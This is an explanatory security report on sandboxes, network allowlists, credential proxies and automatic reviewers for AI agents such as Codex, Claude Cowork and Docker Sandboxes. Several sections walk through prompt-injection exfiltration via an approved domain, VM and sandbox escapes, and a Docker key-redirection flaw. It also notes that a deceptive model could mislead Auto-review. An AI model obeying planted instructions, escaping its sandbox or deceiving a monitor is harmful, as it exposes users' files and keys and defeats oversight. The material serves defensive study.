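On macOS, Codex runs each command under a Seatbelt policy. On Linux, it combines bubblewrap with seccomp and falls back on Landlock in some environments. If macOS can't enforce the chosen policy, Codex refuses to run the command. On Linux and Windows, it refuses combinations of file rules that the system can't support. By default, Claude Code instead runs without its sandbox when a component is missing.

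Windows had no equivalent that OpenAI could simply adopt. When Wiesen joined the Codex team in September 2025, Windows users had to approve nearly every command, including reads, or give Codex full access. He considered three existing Windows tools and rejected them all:

- **AppContainer** isolates apps that know in advance what they will need, whereas a coding agent may call any compiler or package manager on the machine.
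- **Windows Sandbox** is a disposable virtual machine, cut off from the developer's actual files and tools, and Windows Home doesn't include it.
- **Integrity labels** would have opened the workspace to every low-trust process on the computer as well as to Codex.

The team's first design gave sandboxed commands an extra identity. Windows allowed a write only if both the user and that identity had permission for the folder, which worked well for files. To block network access, the design only changed settings that most developer tools follow, which made their connections fail. A malicious program could ignore those settings, and so could a harmless one that handled its own connections.

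Windows Firewall could block traffic properly, but it applies its rules to programs or user accounts, so a rule against Python would also have blocked the developer's own Python programs. Codex therefore creates two Windows accounts, one with a firewall rule that blocks outgoing traffic and one without, and runs each command under the account that fits its permissions. Creating these accounts requires an administrator's approval. Where company policy forbids that, Codex can fall back on the earlier design, which OpenAI's *Windows* describes as having weaker network isolation. "Network off" may therefore be a weaker guarantee on a managed Windows laptop than on a Mac.

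On every system, the kernel enforces only the policy that Codex passes to it. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists a November fix for a bug that could remove the sandbox restrictions from child threads, the separate conversations that a Codex session starts.

### Automatic review

In April 2026 OpenAI added Auto-review, which sends approval requests to a second Codex agent instead of the user. The sandbox stays the same. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls with their output, and the proposed action. Anthropic's classifier receives neither tool output nor the agent's explanations. The Codex reviewer has more context for judging a request, but planted text has more chances to influence it.

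After a refusal, Codex tells the main agent not to seek the same result through a workaround. The agent must find a safer method or ask the user. Codex ends the agent's turn after three refusals in a row, or ten within the last fifty reviews.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After the refusals, Codex found a safer method in four cases and stopped to ask in three. With manual approval, users would have been interrupted 720 times.

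A reviewer that approves 99% of requests could be too permissive, so its refusal rate on dangerous requests matters more. In OpenAI's synthetic tests, it refused 90.3% of actions that went beyond the agent's task. It refused 99.3% of prompt-injection cases involving data theft or the running of an attacker's code, and 90.2% when the test also included deletion and tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the additional cases it missed were not very serious.

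In the outside test that Anthropic commissioned, the sandbox and the reviewer together stopped only about 70% of the injection attacks that would otherwise have worked in the runs with GPT-5.6 Sol. This doesn't necessarily conflict with OpenAI's result. OpenAI measured how the reviewer judged the requests it received, but an attack on the whole product can also succeed through an action that never needed approval. Anthropic notes that OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the results came out, so the current version may do better.

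Trębacz and colleagues don't present Auto-review as a guarantee. Their own testers misled it, and a deceptive model could write a harmless-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check its actions.

### How OpenAI runs Codex internally

OpenAI (2026) described in May how it configures Codex for its own staff. Administrators allow only the read-only and workspace-write modes, and employees can't override that restriction. Auto-review handles requests to exceed a mode's limits. The network policy allows expected domains, blocks some others, including a public text-sharing site, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Codex keeps its login credentials in the operating system's protected store.

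Some of these settings are looser than the product's defaults. The published configuration makes a whole development folder writable, so an agent fixing one test could alter every project an employee keeps there. It also lets commands contact services on the laptop and lets certain read-only GitHub and server-management commands run outside the sandbox without approval. These looser settings are sensible for daily work, but they show that even OpenAI finds the defaults impractical for its own engineers.

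OpenAI also logs prompts, approval decisions, tool results and blocked connections. An ordinary security log might record that a process opened a file, but not what the user had asked for. When an alert arrives, an AI agent compares it with the Codex logs and passes its analysis to the security team. Customers have to turn on this kind of log export themselves.

### The cost of tight defaults

The best evidence that strict limits can backfire comes from Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI, who report that frustrated users switch to full access, approve commands they don't understand, or write rules that are far too broad. In traffic from OpenAI's own employees, they found a "sizable minority" who had allowed every command beginning with "python", and one person who had given standing approval for Codex to launch another copy of itself with no sandbox and no prompts. Banning full access would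 not by itself have stopped them, because a broad rule lets commands run outside the sandbox in any mode.

Public complaints are more varied. In *Codex (Cloud) Secret Injection*, a forum thread from the cloud version's research preview, a developer couldn't install private dependencies because the necessary token never reached the setup script. Another user found that secrets worked in the test terminal but not in actual tasks. This was apparently a product fault, but the people affected saw it as another case of security getting in the way. In *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, the original poster asked whether the reviewer could be switched off. Auto-review's extra model calls add to the user's Codex usage. Anthropic, by contrast, stopped charging for its classifier on most plans when it made auto mode the default.

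A few forum threads can't show how common these problems are, and Trębacz and colleagues don't report how many users choose full access. Still, a default protects only those who keep it. OpenAI takes this into account in its advice on reducing interruptions, which is to add the folders a developer needs and approve narrow commands, such as one that runs the project's tests, instead of all use of a programming language.

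### Codex and Claude Code as they stand in late 2026

OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions guide from September 2026, still recommends "Ask for approval" for most tasks. In the desktop app, users must enable automatic review and full access in the settings before either appears in the menu. Claude Code has gone the other way on its Pro, Max and Team plans:

| Default | Codex | Claude Code |
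|---|---|---|
| Sandbox for terminal commands | On | Off |
| Network access for commands | Off | Available, if the classifier allows the command |
| Reading outside the project | Almost anywhere | Anything the user's account can read |
| Routine commands inside the project | Run without review | The classifier checks them |
| Requests that carry more risk | The user decides | The classifier decides |

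Codex's default is safer if an agent misreads its task and tries to change files outside the project on the laptop, because the operating system blocks the command whether or not anyone recognises the danger. Claude Code has an advantage within the project because its classifier checks for uncommitted work before a Git command that could discard it. Codex's sandbox protects the commit history but lets a command delete uncommitted files.

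Codex would be weakest against an attack like Anthropic's phishing exercise, because it would ask the employee whom the email had already deceived to approve network access. Claude Code's classifier is meant to refuse such an upload even if the user wants it. With Codex set to workspace-write and "never", the upload would fail without a user or classifier having to judge it. That gives stronger protection for tasks that don't need the network, such as fixing most failing tests. For tasks that do, developers can combine a sandbox with an automatic reviewer in either product, but neither does so by default.

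## Claude Cowork: a virtual machine and a leak through an approved domain

Anthropic released Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, as a research preview in January 2026. A user connects a folder and asks Claude, for example, to sort a year's receipts or compare two contracts. Claude often does this by writing and running code, as Claude Code would, but most Cowork users can't read that code.

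Anthropic decided that it couldn't expect office workers to understand and review terminal commands as developers do in Claude Code. Cowork therefore runs commands in a virtual machine (VM), a boundary that is always on and doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. According to Anthropic's *Security and data handling*, the edition for government agencies runs shell commands without asking the user for approval because they are inside the VM.

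The remaining permission prompts mostly concern actions an office worker can judge. Cowork asks before it permanently deletes files or uses an application on the user's screen. By default, company employees must also approve any connector tool that can change something, such as one that sends email, for each task.

Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* still tells users to watch for suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection. Willison considers it unfair to ask this of people who don't program, and the security firm PromptArmor agreed with him in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*. Anthropic acknowledges in its guidance that users can't check every command, and suggests that they look out for files or websites they never mentioned. That is easier, but a file can already have been sent out by the time anyone notices.

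### What the virtual machine could reach

The first version of Claude Cowork ran the whole agent on the user's computer in a Linux VM with its own kernel, using the hypervisor supplied with macOS or Windows. According to Anthropic, the agent could access only two parts of the host from inside the VM: the folder the user had selected and Claude's own `.claude` folder. This restricted what the agent could read much more tightly than the defaults of Claude Code and Codex do.

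Anthropic offers three ways to mount a folder:

- **Read-only** lets Claude read the files without changing them.
- **Read-write** lets it create, change and delete files.
- **Read-write-no-delete** lets it create and change files but not delete them.

The last mode prevents an obvious accident, but a program that can write to a file can usually overwrite its contents, so backups still matter. Companies can restrict which folders their employees may mount. The program that enforces this has to follow any symbolic link, a file that points to another location, before it checks the path. Otherwise a link inside a permitted folder could lead to a file outside it.

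The user's credentials stay in the host's keychain, the operating system's encrypted store. The VM receives only a token for that session. The token has reduced permissions and can be revoked without affecting the user's login, so anyone who finds a leaked token gets much less access than the user has. These measures don't protect a password saved in a spreadsheet in the connected folder.

The folder limit could also be bypassed. In July 2026, researchers at Accomplish AI used a flaw in the VM's Linux kernel to read and write files across the host Mac, including SSH keys and cloud credentials, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*. Cowork had given the VM access to far more of the Mac's files than the selected folder, and relied on the VM's own kernel, rather than the hypervisor, to keep the agent out of the rest. Anthropic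 closed the report as "informative" and issued no direct fix, though the next version of Cowork ran in the cloud by default.

Anthropic had also rejected an earlier report from the security firm Armadin, which described a way to take over the sandbox and remove its network limits. According to SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026), Anthropic replied that an attacker would already need to be running code on the host. That objection is reasonable to some extent for Armadin's attack, but much less so for Accomplish AI's, which the researchers say started with a connected folder and one short message to Claude. Anthropic counts six main isolation mechanisms in Cowork, of which only two would still work if an agent gained full control of the VM.

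### Moving the agent loop to the host

Running everything inside the VM had a security advantage over Claude Code, because no process outside the VM could exempt a command from running in it. But if the VM failed to start, Claude couldn't start either, so the user had a frozen program with nothing to help them repair it.

Anthropic therefore moved the agent loop out of the VM and left code execution inside. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, the desktop application on the host handles the conversation, reads and writes files in connected folders and fetches web pages. Shell commands and any code Claude writes still run in the VM, which filters their network traffic and system calls.

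Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal, and it is probably right about code, because Cowork runs no commands while the VM is unavailable. It reports that the workspace is unavailable and waits for it to recover. The file tools have lost more protection, because once they run on the host, a permission check in the desktop application keeps them inside the connected folders. A mistake in that check could expose files that the VM protected in the original design.

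Anthropic moved local tool servers to the host too. They had been hard to audit inside the VM and tended to break when it was updated. Some also needed to talk to programs on the host, such as a database. They now have the same permissions as any other program the user runs, and companies can disable them on managed computers. Computer use, in which Claude clicks and types in the user's applications, has no sandbox. Claude can use an application that the user has approved to open or delete files outside the connected folders.

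### From the laptop to Anthropic's servers

The claude.ai chat service has always run code on Anthropic's servers, not on the user's computer. Each session gets a temporary gVisor container with no access to the user's disk and no files from earlier sessions. The container mainly protects Anthropic's systems from the code, and customers from one another. A mistake can do little damage, but Claude also can't work directly on the user's files, for example to tidy a folder.

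Cowork has since mostly moved to this arrangement. New tasks on the individual Pro and Max plans have run in the cloud since 6 October 2026, even if the user starts them on a desktop computer. Cloud sessions are on by default for Team customers and off by default for Enterprise customers. The government edition still runs commands in a local VM.

| | claude.ai code execution | Cowork, local session | Cowork, cloud session |
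|---|---|---|---|
| Agent loop | Anthropic's servers | User's computer, outside the VM | Temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers |
| Commands and code | gVisor container | Linux VM on the user's computer | The same temporary sandbox |
| Files on the user's computer | No access | Connected folders | Connected folders, while the desktop app is online |

A cloud session can't reach the user's home or office network. All its traffic passes through an external proxy that code in the sandbox can't reconfigure. The sandbox holds only session tokens that expire within hours, and the tokens for connectors such as email never enter it. This setup protects the laptop from Claude's code better than a local VM does. But Anthropic's servers process every local file that Claude opens, which some companies won't accept. Anthropic also warns that a cloud sandbox doesn't change what Claude may do with the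 folders and accounts the user has connected.

### The leak through Anthropic's own service

Two days after Cowork's release, PromptArmor showed that it could send a user's files to a stranger. In the firm's test, Claude read hidden instructions in a file the user had supplied, then uploaded a confidential loan document to the testers' Anthropic account. Cowork never asked for approval. The test used Claude Haiku, Anthropic's smallest model, but Claude Opus 4.5, which resists injection better, sent out customer records the same way in another test.

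The VM's egress control was working correctly. It allowed traffic to only a few domains, including Anthropic's, because Cowork needs Anthropic's API to function. That API also stores files, and the key sent with a request determines whose storage the file goes into. The planted instructions had supplied the attacker's key. The proxy let the upload through because it was going to an approved domain, and Anthropic's servers accepted it because the key was valid.

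Keeping the user's credentials out of the VM didn't prevent the leak, because the attacker wanted the files and supplied their own key. Most advice on credentials addresses a different risk, which is what a thief could do with the victim's key.

A request to an online service has a destination, a function it calls and an account it acts for. A domain allowlist checks only the destination. Anthropic used to think of its list as a set of safe places for Claude to contact, but now thinks of it as a grant of capability, because allowing a domain allows every function reachable there. If the developer with the failing test allows GitHub's domain so that the agent can download a library, the allowlist alone won't stop the agent from posting a comment or uploading a file there, using any account whose credentials it has.

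According to PromptArmor, Rehberger had reported the same weakness in claude.ai before Cowork existed, and Anthropic acknowledged the report without fixing the problem. The flaw became considerably more serious when Cowork launched, because Cowork opens whole folders, while a chat service holds only what people choose to upload.

### What the fix covers

TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reports that after the disclosure, Anthropic promised to update the VM. The update added a second proxy, inside the VM, that intercepts and reads requests to Anthropic's API. It passes only those that carry the token issued to that VM for that session. It also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch something for the agent.

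Anthropic put the check in the VM because its servers can't distinguish a request from Cowork from one sent by any other customer's program, and it is normal for customers to upload files with their own keys. Inside the VM, the request is known to come from a Cowork session, which should use no key but its own. The check can be relied on only if the agent hasn't taken control of the VM.

The fix works because Anthropic issues the token, runs the service and builds the VM. Anthropic doesn't have that control over other companies' domains. In its security review of Cowork, Pluto Security found that the default list of approved domains for Team and Enterprise customers included GitHub and the package registries PyPI and npm. Those services don't use Cowork's session token. They have their own accounts, which anyone can open, and they allow uploads as well as downloads.

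A company could get closer to the same protection with a filter that inspects requests to these services too. Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* describes a firewall that can match a request's path, method and headers as well as its hostname. A customer might use such rules to let an agent download packages from a registry but block all other requests. But someone has to write the rules for each service and update them when the service changes. If the agent must upload to a service, such as GitHub, the rules would also have to distinguish the user's account from everyone else's. For most companies, a shorter allowlist is probably more realistic. Enterprise customers' cloud sessions start with no network access.

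The allowlist also doesn't cover web search, web fetching or connected tool servers, including Claude's Chrome extension, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*. Web fetching can open only search results and addresses that the user has shared, which reduces the risk. The government edition applies the allowlist to web fetching too. Pluto Security recommends that companies turn off web search if they rely on network limits to keep data from leaving, but many office tasks need web search.

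### The Vercel Sandbox flaw

In Cowork's case, the files went to the domain that the proxy had checked. But a flaw in Vercel Sandbox, a service from the cloud company Vercel for running untrusted code, let data continue to a destination that its filter had not checked. The security startup AIR published the finding on 12 October 2026, and Smalley (2026) reported it the next day in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*.

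AIR's researchers exploited the way servers handle digital certificates, the files that computers use to prove their identity to each other. The sandbox connected only to an approved server, so the filter allowed the connection. While handling a certificate that the researchers had designed, that server sent a request containing the data to a server they controlled.

This flaw is harder to fix than Cowork's leak. Anthropic could add a check to its own service's traffic because it knew what a legitimate request looked like, but Vercel would have to prevent an exchange between two servers that may both belong to other people. AIR's co-founder Niv Hoffman told Smalley that Vercel had asked for time because it didn't yet know how to make a patch. Vercel didn't immediately respond to Smalley's request for comment, so this account comes from AIR, the firm that reported the flaw. AIR found no sign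 that anyone had used it in an attack but couldn't rule that out, and the flaw seemed to have been there for a long time.

To find problems of this kind, Vercel had offered outside researchers up to $1 million in total for sandbox escapes, in a program that ran from 18 August to 1 September (Vercel, 2026). The largest reward, $50,000 per report, was for reading or changing another customer's data. Someone who runs an agent on their own company's secrets has at least as much reason to worry about the network filter as about access by other customers.

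Vercel Sandbox's isolation also had a flaw that October. A Linux kernel bug let a guest VM read its host's memory in Vercel's live service, according to The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026). Researchers ran code on the host only in laboratory tests.

That bug qualifies a lesson Anthropic drew in May, when it wrote that hypervisors, seccomp and gVisor had been dependable across its products while its own allowlist proxy had failed. A component that attackers have tested for years can still contain a serious flaw, and Cowork's local VM includes both long-tested components and Anthropic's own newer code. It still makes sense for a company to review its own new code first, since fewer people have attacked it.

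### What security teams cannot see

Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on their employees' computers. It records what programs do and alerts the security team to anything suspicious. The isolation that confines Claude to Cowork's VM also prevents EDR on the host from monitoring the commands that run inside it. From the host, the VM looks like a single program. This may rule out Cowork for companies that have to show auditors they can see what happens on every computer.

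Attackers could also exploit this blind spot. Cowork starts its VM from image files that the user's account can change, and it doesn't check them for changes. Malware already on the computer could use these files to run its own code where EDR doesn't monitor it, although it would gain no new permissions. Defenders can detect this from outside the VM with Detection.FYI's rule *Claude Cowork VM Boot Image Tamper*, which raises an alert when any program other than Claude changes the images.

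Anthropic's main substitute for EDR is a record of events that companies can send to their own monitoring systems. According to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, by default an event shows which tool Claude used, whether it succeeded and how long it took, but leaves out the user's prompt and the tool's inputs, so an analyst could see that Claude had run a command but not which one. Companies can add the missing content for sessions that start in the desktop app, but not for those that start on the web or a phone.

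More detailed logs wouldn't always help. Anthropic observes that when a planted instruction leads an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. It therefore prefers to scan the content Claude reads as it arrives, even though this slows Claude down and misses some attacks.

Companies can now monitor Cowork more closely than they could at launch. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* once stated that Cowork's activity appeared in neither audit logs nor the Compliance API, which companies use to retrieve records of their employees' sessions. The Compliance API now includes that activity. In a beta for macOS and Windows, companies can also run their own EDR sensor inside the local VM and have it report to the console they already use. The sensor doesn't work in cloud sessions, where most new Cowork tasks on individual plans now run, so a company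 that allows cloud sessions has to rely on Anthropic's records of them.

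## Docker Sandboxes: API keys kept outside the sandbox

Claude Cowork's VM can use a weaker session token because Anthropic runs the service that accepts it. A coding agent also has to use other companies' services, such as GitHub, which require one of their own keys. Some products use a credential proxy for these services.

### The Git proxy of Claude Code on the web

In Claude Code on the web, Git runs inside the sandbox, while the user's GitHub token and signing keys stay outside. Git logs in to Anthropic's proxy with a custom credential of limited scope. When the agent pushes code (uploads its changes), the proxy verifies that credential and checks which repository and branch (a separate line of work within a project) the push would change. The proxy attaches the real token and forwards the request to GitHub only after these checks.

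If the developer with the failing test runs the job this way, the agent can push its fix to the branch configured for the session. If a planted instruction in an error report leads the agent to try to overwrite the main branch, the proxy blocks the push, even if the developer's token would permit it. A domain allowlist would let both pushes through. But Anthropic had to write a proxy that can interpret Git operations, and checking another service as closely would require another proxy built for that service.

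### How Docker Sandboxes handles a key

Docker Sandboxes uses one proxy for many services. It runs Claude Code, Codex and other agents in microVMs on the developer's computer, and also has a cloud version. Docker's *Isolation layers* lists five layers that protect the host: the hypervisor, the network controls, a separate copy of Docker's container software, the workspace and the credential proxy. According to Docker's *Security model*, the agent has full control inside its microVM, including administrator rights. It can therefore install whatever a project needs, but it could also read any key stored in the VM.

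Leaving keys where sandboxed code can reach them has created security risks in other products. In April, Daytona (2026), which also runs sandboxes for agents, told customers affected by a flaw to replace their API keys and search their audit logs for unexplained activity. The flaw affected sandboxes in which code could gain administrator rights.

Docker's *Manage credentials* explains how its proxy avoids this. For an Anthropic API key, the process is:

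1. The developer stores the key on the host. Docker Sandboxes puts it in the operating system's keychain or, on Linux machines without one, in a file that only file permissions protect.
2. Inside the sandbox, the agent gets a placeholder, such as the text "proxy-managed", where it would normally find the key.
3. The agent sends a request to Anthropic with the placeholder in it, and the proxy on the host intercepts the request.
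4. The proxy checks whether the destination belongs to a service whose key this sandbox may use. Docker's built-in list has four domains for Anthropic and six for GitHub.
5. If it does, the proxy looks up the real key, writes it over the placeholder in the request's header (the part that carries login details) and forwards the request.

The proxy inserts keys only into encrypted requests and forwards unencrypted ones without them, so nobody on the network can read the keys in transit.

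Overwriting the header would probably also have helped against the Cowork leak, in which planted instructions supplied the attacker's Anthropic key. If a proxy had replaced that key with the user's, the stolen file would have gone to the user's own account.

A key can still enter the sandbox if a service repeats the request's headers in an error message, as some do. When developers set up a secret for a service outside the standard list, the proxy looks for the key in each response and masks it, but Docker warns that this can't catch every form in which the service might return it. The author of an agent package can also turn off the protection for tokens from a browser-style login, which lets the real token into the sandbox.

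Stored keys are available to every sandbox on the machine unless the developer restricts them to one. This saves work for developers who run several agents, but one badly configured sandbox can put a shared key at risk.

Other companies have adopted much the same design. Novita's *Sandbox secret* describes a proxy that replaces a placeholder with the real secret only if the destination is on that secret's own allowlist. All these products depend on step 4, because a proxy that misidentifies the destination will send the key to the wrong server.

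### CVE-2026-136998: a key sent to the wrong server

Docker decides which domains can receive the API keys for its built-in agents. Developers can also install third-party kits, which are packaged agent configurations from a registry, a Git repository or a local folder. Each kit's author proposes which domains should receive the developer's keys, and the developer's approval is the main safeguard against a bad proposal.

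Version 0.43.0, released on 15 September 2026, introduced a consent system for these approvals. When the developer approved a kit's request, the program saved the service's name and the approved domains in a record called a binding. Peyton Kennedy, a researcher at the security firm Endor Labs, found that the proxy never checked the list of domains. Endor Labs disclosed the flaw on 30 November in *CVE-2026-136998*, titled after the flaw's number in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

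The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026), the fullest account, reports that before inserting a key, the program checked only that the service had an approval. It then sent the key to any domains listed in the kit's current version. If an update listed a different server, that server would receive the real key without the developer seeing a new prompt. Faisal (2026), in *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Let Malicious AI Agent Kits Steal Developers' API Keys*, reports that the approval was tied to the service's name but not to the kit or its version.

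Kennedy demonstrated the flaw on his own machine. After he approved a kit and replaced it with an altered version, the proxy sent a dummy key to a test server. He also found that an altered kit could add the key's destination to the sandbox's network allowlist without a prompt, so egress control would not have stopped the leak.

The flaw affected every version from 0.43.0 up to, but not including, 0.55.0, on macOS, Windows and Linux. Thirteen built-in services shared the faulty code: Anthropic, Copilot, Cursor, Devin, Droid, GitHub, Google, Groq, Mistral, Nebius, OpenAI, OpenRouter and xAI. Kennedy tested only the Anthropic service, in the local product. It isn't known whether the cloud version, which has a separate store for secrets, ever had the flaw.

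By 1 December nobody had reported a real attack, only a researcher's demonstration. The lack of reports is weak evidence that no attack took place, because the policy log recorded the connection as allowed but didn't record that the proxy had inserted a key. A victim might have noticed an unfamiliar server in the log or unexpected charges from a model provider, but nothing would have shown directly that a key had leaked. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) advises users to review their approvals and replace their keys if they see suspicious activity. Anyone who updated a third-party kit during those eleven weeks has good reason to replace their keys even without suspicious activity, since the log can't rule out a theft.

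### Why the severity scores differ

Endor Labs rates the flaw 8.2 out of 10 (high) under version 3.1 of the CVSS scoring system, while Docker rates it 5.6 (medium) under version 4.0. Endor Labs' own score under version 4.0 is 6.9, so the change of version accounts for half of the 2.6-point gap.

The other half comes from a disagreement about which harms to count. Kennedy's score includes harm to the account that a stolen key opens. Docker's score, which Intruder's *CVE-2026-136998* (2026) reproduces, treats the loss of the key as serious but counts no harm to other systems. Kennedy's approach is more useful to a developer deciding how urgently to respond, because a thief wants the key for the account behind it. Docker's approach has some logic too, because Docker can't know whether a given key opens a small test account or a company's entire codebase.

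Both scores reflect the conditions an attack needs. Kennedy first rated the flaw 9.3, then lowered the score because the developer has to fetch the malicious kit as a file, so an attacker can't exploit the flaw directly over the network. The developer must also approve the service for a third-party kit and then start the altered kit. The approval prompt defaults to no, and an attacker can't pass a kit off as one of Docker's built-in agents.

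### What version 0.55.0 changed

Docker released the fix on 30 November, the day of the disclosure. The domains in a binding now limit where the proxy can send a key, and a kit that requests more domains triggers a new prompt. API keys and login tokens have separate domain lists, so approving a domain for one doesn't approve it for the other. If nobody is there to answer the first prompt, as in an automated job, the sandbox starts without the credential.

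Before the fix, the documentation was inconsistent about this. An earlier edition of Docker's *Manage credentials* said the program would ask again if a kit requested domains outside the existing approval. A few lines later, it called a binding "only an approval record" whose presence authorised the use of the key. The second description matched what Kennedy found in the program, but most developers would have relied on the first. According to the same edition, kits in the oldest format could use credentials without approval, while the current edition says every format requires it.

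Even with the fix, a kit's author can still change the rest of the kit between runs if the developer fetches it from a branch or a folder whose contents can change. Endor Labs therefore advises developers to review such a kit again when they rerun it, according to Faisal.

Docker had already fixed other weaknesses in the product's boundary. The Hacker News' *Critical Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious Guest Code Read and Modify macOS* (2026) reported in September that code inside the microVM could reach files on the host, a flaw Docker had fixed in version 0.42.0. Kennedy also discovered a separate flaw that let an agent use the program's file-copying command to reach files outside its approved folders, including SSH keys. Docker finished fixing it in version 0.51.0 on 3 November. Keeping a key out of the VM is of limited use if the agent can read the host's disk, so the proxy also depends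 on the other layers.

### Reading a key and using its authority

A credential proxy can prevent an agent from reading a key. Preventing the agent from misusing the key's authority is a separate and much harder problem, though people may assume the proxy does this too. For example, an agent that cannot read the GitHub token on the developer's laptop may still be able to misuse the access the token grants.

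Docker's documentation suggests that the proxy fetch this token from GitHub's command-line program on the host, where the developer is already logged in. The agent then acts with the access the developer gave that program, which may cover every repository the developer works on. For example, while fixing the test, the agent might read a planted instruction to delete a branch in an unrelated private repository and send the request to GitHub with the placeholder. The proxy would insert the real token because the destination is on the approved list, and GitHub would accept the request because the developer is allowed to delete the branch. Security researchers call a program tricked into misusing its authority this way a confused deputy.

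The proxy still limits the damage, although it doesn't restore the deleted branch. The attacker never obtains the token, so they can't use it from their own computer or after the sandbox stops, and the developer doesn't have to replace it.

Docker Sandboxes also keeps SSH keys outside the sandbox. By default, it can connect the sandbox to the host's SSH agent, a program that holds the developer's keys and signs login requests with them. Docker explains that code in the sandbox can request a signature but can't read the key. Servers require this kind of signature at login, so a misled coding agent could log in to any server that accepts the key and that the network rules let it reach.

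To limit what the agent can do with a token, the developer needs three more restrictions:

- **Narrow permissions.** If the token covers only the repository with the failing test, GitHub refuses the request to delete a branch elsewhere. The agent can still damage the repository it is working on.
- **A short lifetime.** This mostly helps if the token escapes, as it could have through CVE-2026-136998, because a thief would have an hour's access, say, instead of a year's. It does little against misuse inside the sandbox, where deleting a branch takes a second and the proxy can supply a fresh token whenever the old one expires.
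- **A check on each request.** The proxy can refuse an action that the token permits but the task doesn't require, as Anthropic's Git proxy does with pushes to the wrong branch.

By default, Docker's proxy keeps a token from the GitHub program for 55 minutes before fetching it again. This interval doesn't affect how long GitHub will accept the token, and the program may return the same token each time.

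The table shows what a misled agent, or an attacker who controls it, could still do as the developer adds each restriction:

| How the agent gets access to GitHub | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|
| A broad token inside the sandbox | Someone copies it and uses it anywhere, on all the developer's repositories, until it expires or the developer revokes it |
| The same token behind a proxy that checks only the domain | The agent changes any of those repositories while the sandbox runs |
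| A token for one repository, behind the same proxy | The agent changes or deletes any branch there that the token allows |
| A short-lived token for one repository | The same, but a token that escapes soon stops working |
| The same token, with a check on the branch for every push | The agent pushes bad code to the one branch it may change |

The last two restrictions take more work than the first, because most developers don't have a system that issues short-lived tokens or a proxy that can interpret Git traffic. The network rules in Docker Sandboxes can match the path and parameters of a web request, according to Docker's release notes, so developers can write some checks themselves. They would have to learn how GitHub structures its URLs and keep the rules up to date, and a mistake could block the agent's work or let through a request the rules were meant to stop.

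For the failing test, it may be easier to give the agent no GitHub token. In Docker Sandboxes' clone mode, the agent works on its own copy of the repository. The developer can fetch the finished changes from the sandbox, review them and push them with their own login. Without a token, the agent can't open a pull request (a proposal to merge its changes) or read the project's private issues, but it doesn't need to do either to repair a test.

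### Should an agent have its own identity?

When the agent uses the developer's token, GitHub attributes the agent's actions to the developer. If a branch disappears, GitHub's records alone may not show whether the developer or the agent deleted it. Revoking the token may also log out the developer's own tools.

The alternative is to give the agent its own identity, permissions and log entries. A company could then let the agent read one repository and push to one branch, and could revoke the agent's access without affecting the developer's. But somebody has to create the account, decide what it may do and remove it when the job is over. The agent could also end up with more access than the person instructing it. If a team shares an agent that can open every project, a member with access to only one could ask it about the others.

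Inheriting the user's permissions avoids that problem, because the agent can never do more than its user. It also needs no setup, which probably explains much of its appeal. But it gives the agent all of the user's access, most of which a single task doesn't need.

In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) set out plans for work on this problem at NIST, the American standards agency. They want access systems to distinguish agents from people and to link each agent to the user it acts for. A log could then show that a particular agent deleted the branch on a particular developer's behalf. Combining the two approaches is more useful than using either alone because investigators usually need to know both who gave the order and what carried it out.

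The paper builds mainly on existing standards, including OAuth, which many services already use to issue tokens with limited rights, and SPIFFE, which gives running programs cryptographic identities. Booth and colleagues also ask the public about several harder, unresolved questions, such as whether an agent's identity should last only as long as its task, and how to grant the minimum necessary access when nobody can fully predict what the agent will need to do.

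Project Navi's response to NIST on software-development agents proposes separating the untrusted agent from a secured broker and from a third component with the power to act. The agent would receive leases on particular capabilities, and a person would give informed consent where the system needs human approval. The agent's identity would matter less than the permissions it holds at the time.

Some products already offer both approaches. LangChain's *Sandbox auth proxy* lets code in a sandbox use LangChain's own service with either the permissions the caller can pass on or an explicit list of permissions set by the caller. The explicit list is safer for a job with known limits, such as the failing test, if the developer takes the time to write a short one.

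In November, NIST was still planning its demonstration project. Its concept paper had received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The project's first phase will cover agents inside companies, with software development as one of three possible uses, and may leave agents that individuals run for a later phase. A developer working alone can get much of the benefit now by giving the agent a separate GitHub account with access to one repository and storing that account's token, rather than their own, in the proxy.

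## Generated code that runs outside the sandbox

A credential proxy checks an agent's network requests, but the agent's work also leaves the sandbox as files, which the developer's own programs read and which colleagues may later merge and deploy. In July 2026 the security firm Pillar Security published seven flaws in how OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity, and Cursor handle the boundary between the sandbox and the host. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports that the agent usually stayed within the sandbox's limits and wrote something that a trusted program on the host later ran or treated as safe.

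### What the agent writes and what the host runs

Cohen and colleagues divide the boundary into three layers: direct execution (what the agent's processes can run), workspace writes (which files the agent can create or change) and host trust (what programs outside the sandbox later do with those files). A sandbox limits only the first two.

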